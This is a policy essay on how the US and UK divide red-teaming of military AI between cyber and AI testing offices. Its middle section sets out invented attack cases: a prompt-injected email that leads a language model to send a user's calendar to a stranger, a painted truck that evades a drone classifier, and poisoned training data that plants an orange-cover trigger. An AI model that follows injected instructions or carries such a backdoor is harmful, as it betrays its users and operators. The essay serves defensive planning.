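The Department of Defense already divides responsibility for simulated attacks on its own networks. Under *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction from the department's CIO, a service or agency nominates a team. The NSA evaluates how well the team imitates an opponent and how safely it works, then sends a recommendation to Cyber Command. If Cyber Command accredits the team, the team may operate across the department's networks, but the authorizing official for each system must grant access for each event. The CIO settles challenges to certification decisions.

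A certified team has three roles: attacking a system in development, often in open cooperation with its owner; attacking a live network while only a few trusted people know; and playing a particular opponent in an exercise. The organisation it attacked must then write a plan, with dates, for correcting the findings. An AI red team like the one DeHenre proposed would benefit from the same rule, because programme managers could not simply ignore its report.

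The instruction was partly a response to gaps that the department's inspector general had identified almost four years earlier, in March 2020. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) also describes it as meant to close known gaps in governance.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the use of these teams in operational tests and pays for their part in many exercises. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a case in which testers supplied evidence for somebody else's decision. The 16th Air Force wanted to extend a new information technology service from a few bases to the whole Department of the Air Force, and asked DOT&E about the risks. The 16th Air Force's commander used the assessment in deciding to approve the expansion.

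Operational testing can be too slow for machine-learning models, though. Air Force testers finished the last cyber attacks on the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, more than five years after operational testing began. Engineers could retrain a classifier dozens of times in that period.

The red teams are also short of resources. DOT&E described "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" in fiscal 2022. Three years later it reported that the teams found it harder to gain and keep access to networks. Better defences may explain this, but DOT&E also said the teams needed more resources.

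Very little of this work has involved AI. Only one of the 72 cyber assessment events that DOT&E listed for fiscal 2025 was an AI assessment. DOT&E staff did join a Navy event in October 2024 that paired attacking and defending AI tools. They also hosted three working groups, which included the CDAO, on the methods and tools that "counter-AI/ML Red Teams" would need. The right offices are therefore talking, but they seem to be at an early stage. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* asks for cyber testers who know more about AI, but it means AI as a tool for attacking and defending networks.

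The certification scheme could still accommodate model testers. The NSA is already responsible for setting standards for cyber staff who reinforce a certified team, and it could write a standard for machine learning specialists. Joining the scheme would also have a practical benefit, because the Department of Defense wants a common approval process for red-team tools so that accredited teams do not need a separate authorization for each toolkit. An AI test body outside the scheme might have to wait for permission to run its own attack software.

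### Britain and other allies

The United Kingdom divides the work more loosely. In November 2024 the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), with £8.22 million of public money, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. Plexal, the company that leads LASR's work with industry, lists other partners including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the AI Safety Institute, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research organisation). In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would also work with the defence laboratory.

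The UK government told Parliament that the NCSC is the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". Britain has thus given the leading technical role to a cyber institution, supported by researchers, instead of creating a rival office.

None of these bodies appears to decide whether a military system may operate. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes research, advice on secure practice and help for companies that want to sell the results. The AI Security Institute concentrates on the harm people could do with AI, such as developing chemical weapons, so a painted truck is only marginally relevant to its work. The Ministry of Defence presumably still decides whether an army drone may operate. There seems to be no public account of LASR's research leading the ministry to change or reject a model, so the British arrangement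 is better evidence that offices can share expertise than that they can settle a dispute over approval.

Incident response may bring cyber and AI offices closer. The Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), the plans include legislative changes and new incident response. They concern AI risks in general, and it is unclear how far they will cover military models.

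LASR is a British partnership, not a NATO test centre. Britain did announce it at a NATO conference and present it as a way to keep the alliance ahead in an "AI arms race", according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*.

Canada provides a closer military parallel, though in electronic warfare rather than AI. DOT&E reports that under a 2020–2025 agreement, the United States simulated anti-ship missile attacks on Canadian warships to test their electronic defences. Allies could attack each other's classifiers in the same way. An allied team would probably try patterns that the classifier's own engineers had not thought of, but the team's government would then know about the weaknesses it found.

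### Three attacks under three designs

In the first invented case, a language model on an office network reads an email from outside. The email contains hidden instructions to send the user's calendar to a stranger, and the model follows them. The DoD's GenAI.mil portal now offers several such models, since ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

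In the second, a drone's classifier labels the painted truck as a shed. In the third, the Navy buys a model that identifies ships in satellite pictures. The vendor trained it partly on photographs from a public website, where an opponent had posted hundreds of pictures of warships with orange lifeboat covers and labelled them as fishing boats. As a result, the model labels any warship with orange covers as a fishing boat.

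| Case | Design | Who would notice | Who could test | Who could stop its use | Where a gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Cyber ownership | Network defenders, from the logs | Cyber red team | Cyber Defense Command | Staff block one email but do not measure how often reworded ones work |
| Prompt injection | Separate AI office | Network defenders or the user | AI testers | Cyber Defense Command, if warned | AI testers may never see the logs |
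| Prompt injection | Division | Network defenders | AI testers with a cyber red team | Cyber Defense Command | Logs may reach the testers late |
| Painted pattern | Cyber ownership | Analysts with another sensor | Cyber office, if it has hired model testers | Unit commander or authorizing official | Nobody may have tested the classifier with paint |
| Painted pattern | Separate AI office | The same analysts | AI testers | Unit commander or authorizing official | The official may ignore the test |
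| Painted pattern | Division | The same analysts | AI testers | Unit commander or authorizing official | Analysts may not know which office to tell |
| Poisoned purchase | Cyber ownership | The vendor, or perhaps nobody | Cyber staff can inspect the vendor's security | Authorizing official | The vendor's computers may be secure and its data still poisoned |
| Poisoned purchase | Separate AI office | The vendor, or testers who search for triggers | AI testers, if they get the parameters or data | Authorizing official, if persuaded | The office cannot make the vendor hand anything over |
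| Poisoned purchase | Division | The vendor or the testers | AI testers check the model; cyber staff check the vendor | Authorizing official | The contract may not give access to the data |

Cyber ownership works best for the prompt injection, because defenders can see the connection through which the stolen calendar leaves the network and can cut off the model's access to email within minutes. AI testers can help afterwards by rewording the injection hundreds of times and trying it on every model in the portal, since a wording that fails on one model may work on another.

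Under any of these designs, an office in Washington is unlikely to be the first to notice the painted trucks. Noticing them depends on an analyst who sees a truck on radar where the classifier has found a shed. The analyst then needs to know whom to tell, which is harder with two offices unless they share one reporting address. The Navy's experience suggests that preparation helps. DOT&E found that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team attacks, and credited an embedded defence team and responses planned in advance. A drone unit could have a similar plan that tells analysts to save the images, warn other units and stop relying on the classifier's labels.

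Division helps most before the drone flies, because the testers know to try paint and the official has to read the result.

The poisoned model is the hardest case under any design. Even with full access to the parameters, the testers could miss the orange covers, because they would be looking for one trigger among an enormous number of possibilities. They would have a better chance if they could see the training photographs and notice that hundreds of warships were mislabelled. Only the vendor has those photographs, so the Navy would need to secure access to them in the purchase contract.

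### Duplication, accountability and delay

Two offices may duplicate each other's work. When LASR began, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* remarked that the AI Safety Institute seemed to cover much of the same ground. In the US, a vendor might have to answer the same questions from cyber assessors and AI testers. A shared file would prevent most of this repetition, but some overlap is worth keeping because the two teams may find different ways to make a system fail.

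Competition for staff would be more damaging, because few people are expert in both cybersecurity and machine learning, as a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA writes in The Cipher Brief. Formally dividing the work could also make the existing separation between the two groups permanent.

Joint exercises would reduce the problem. At several commands, cyber red teams already work alongside defenders to find weaknesses, which the system's owners repair almost at once. For an AI model, the red teams would also need to try new attacks after the repair.

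Accountability could also become unclear. If a drone misses a missile launcher, the authorizing official can blame the test, and the testers can reply that the official accepted the risk. The Department of Defense has had to divide responsibility for the cloud services it buys. Under its *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025), the organisation that uses the service is responsible for including cybersecurity terms in the contract, and the authorizing official is accountable for them.

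A similar rule for models could make the programme responsible for arranging the test, the test body for its accuracy, and the official for the decision. If the test body predicted that the classifier would miss 10% of painted vehicles, and the classifier missed 40% in the field under the same conditions, investigators would start with the test body. They would start with the official if the test body had predicted 40% and the official had signed without conditions.

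The third objection is that dividing the work would delay approval, which already takes some programmes years. Any serious test takes time whichever office runs it, so division adds only the time spent passing evidence between offices and waiting for a free tester. GAO has recommended that the DoD involve testers in acquisition strategies and test in repeated rounds, which would let testers attack early versions of a model while the programme is still preparing its approval file.

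A queue could still form if programmes sent the test body more models than its staff could test. Under the cyber red-team rules, each part of the department must report its unmet requests to the CIO every year, which makes this kind of shortfall visible. But red teams are still in short supply, which suggests that reporting the shortfall is not enough to produce more testers.

### The vendor's share of responsibility

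Much of the defence of a purchased model depends on the company that built it. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael is also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so the CDAO answers to him.

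Michael's remark was about a different danger, that people could use powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos as cyber weapons. A company can train its model to refuse to write malicious software without making it resistant to a hidden instruction in an email. His view therefore supports asking more of vendors, but it does not show that their safeguards would protect a military user from prompt injection, evasion or poisoning.

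Only vendors can do some of the necessary work, such as recording where their training data came from, protecting the model's parameters and warning customers before changing a model. Vincent notes that the bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would add voluntary guidance for large AI contractors to its reporting requirements. But a company can report only the weaknesses it knows about, and it has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly. A military buyer should therefore have the right to attack the model before paying for it.

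The military also has to test the combined system it uses. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven platform during a combat operation called Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Anthropic can test Claude and Palantir can test Maven, but neither company is likely to know everything about the command's data, its procedures or what its opponents have learned. Military testers could plant false reports in a copy of the system and measure how often the model repeated them and how often the analysts noticed. They would need to repeat the test whenever either company changed its product.
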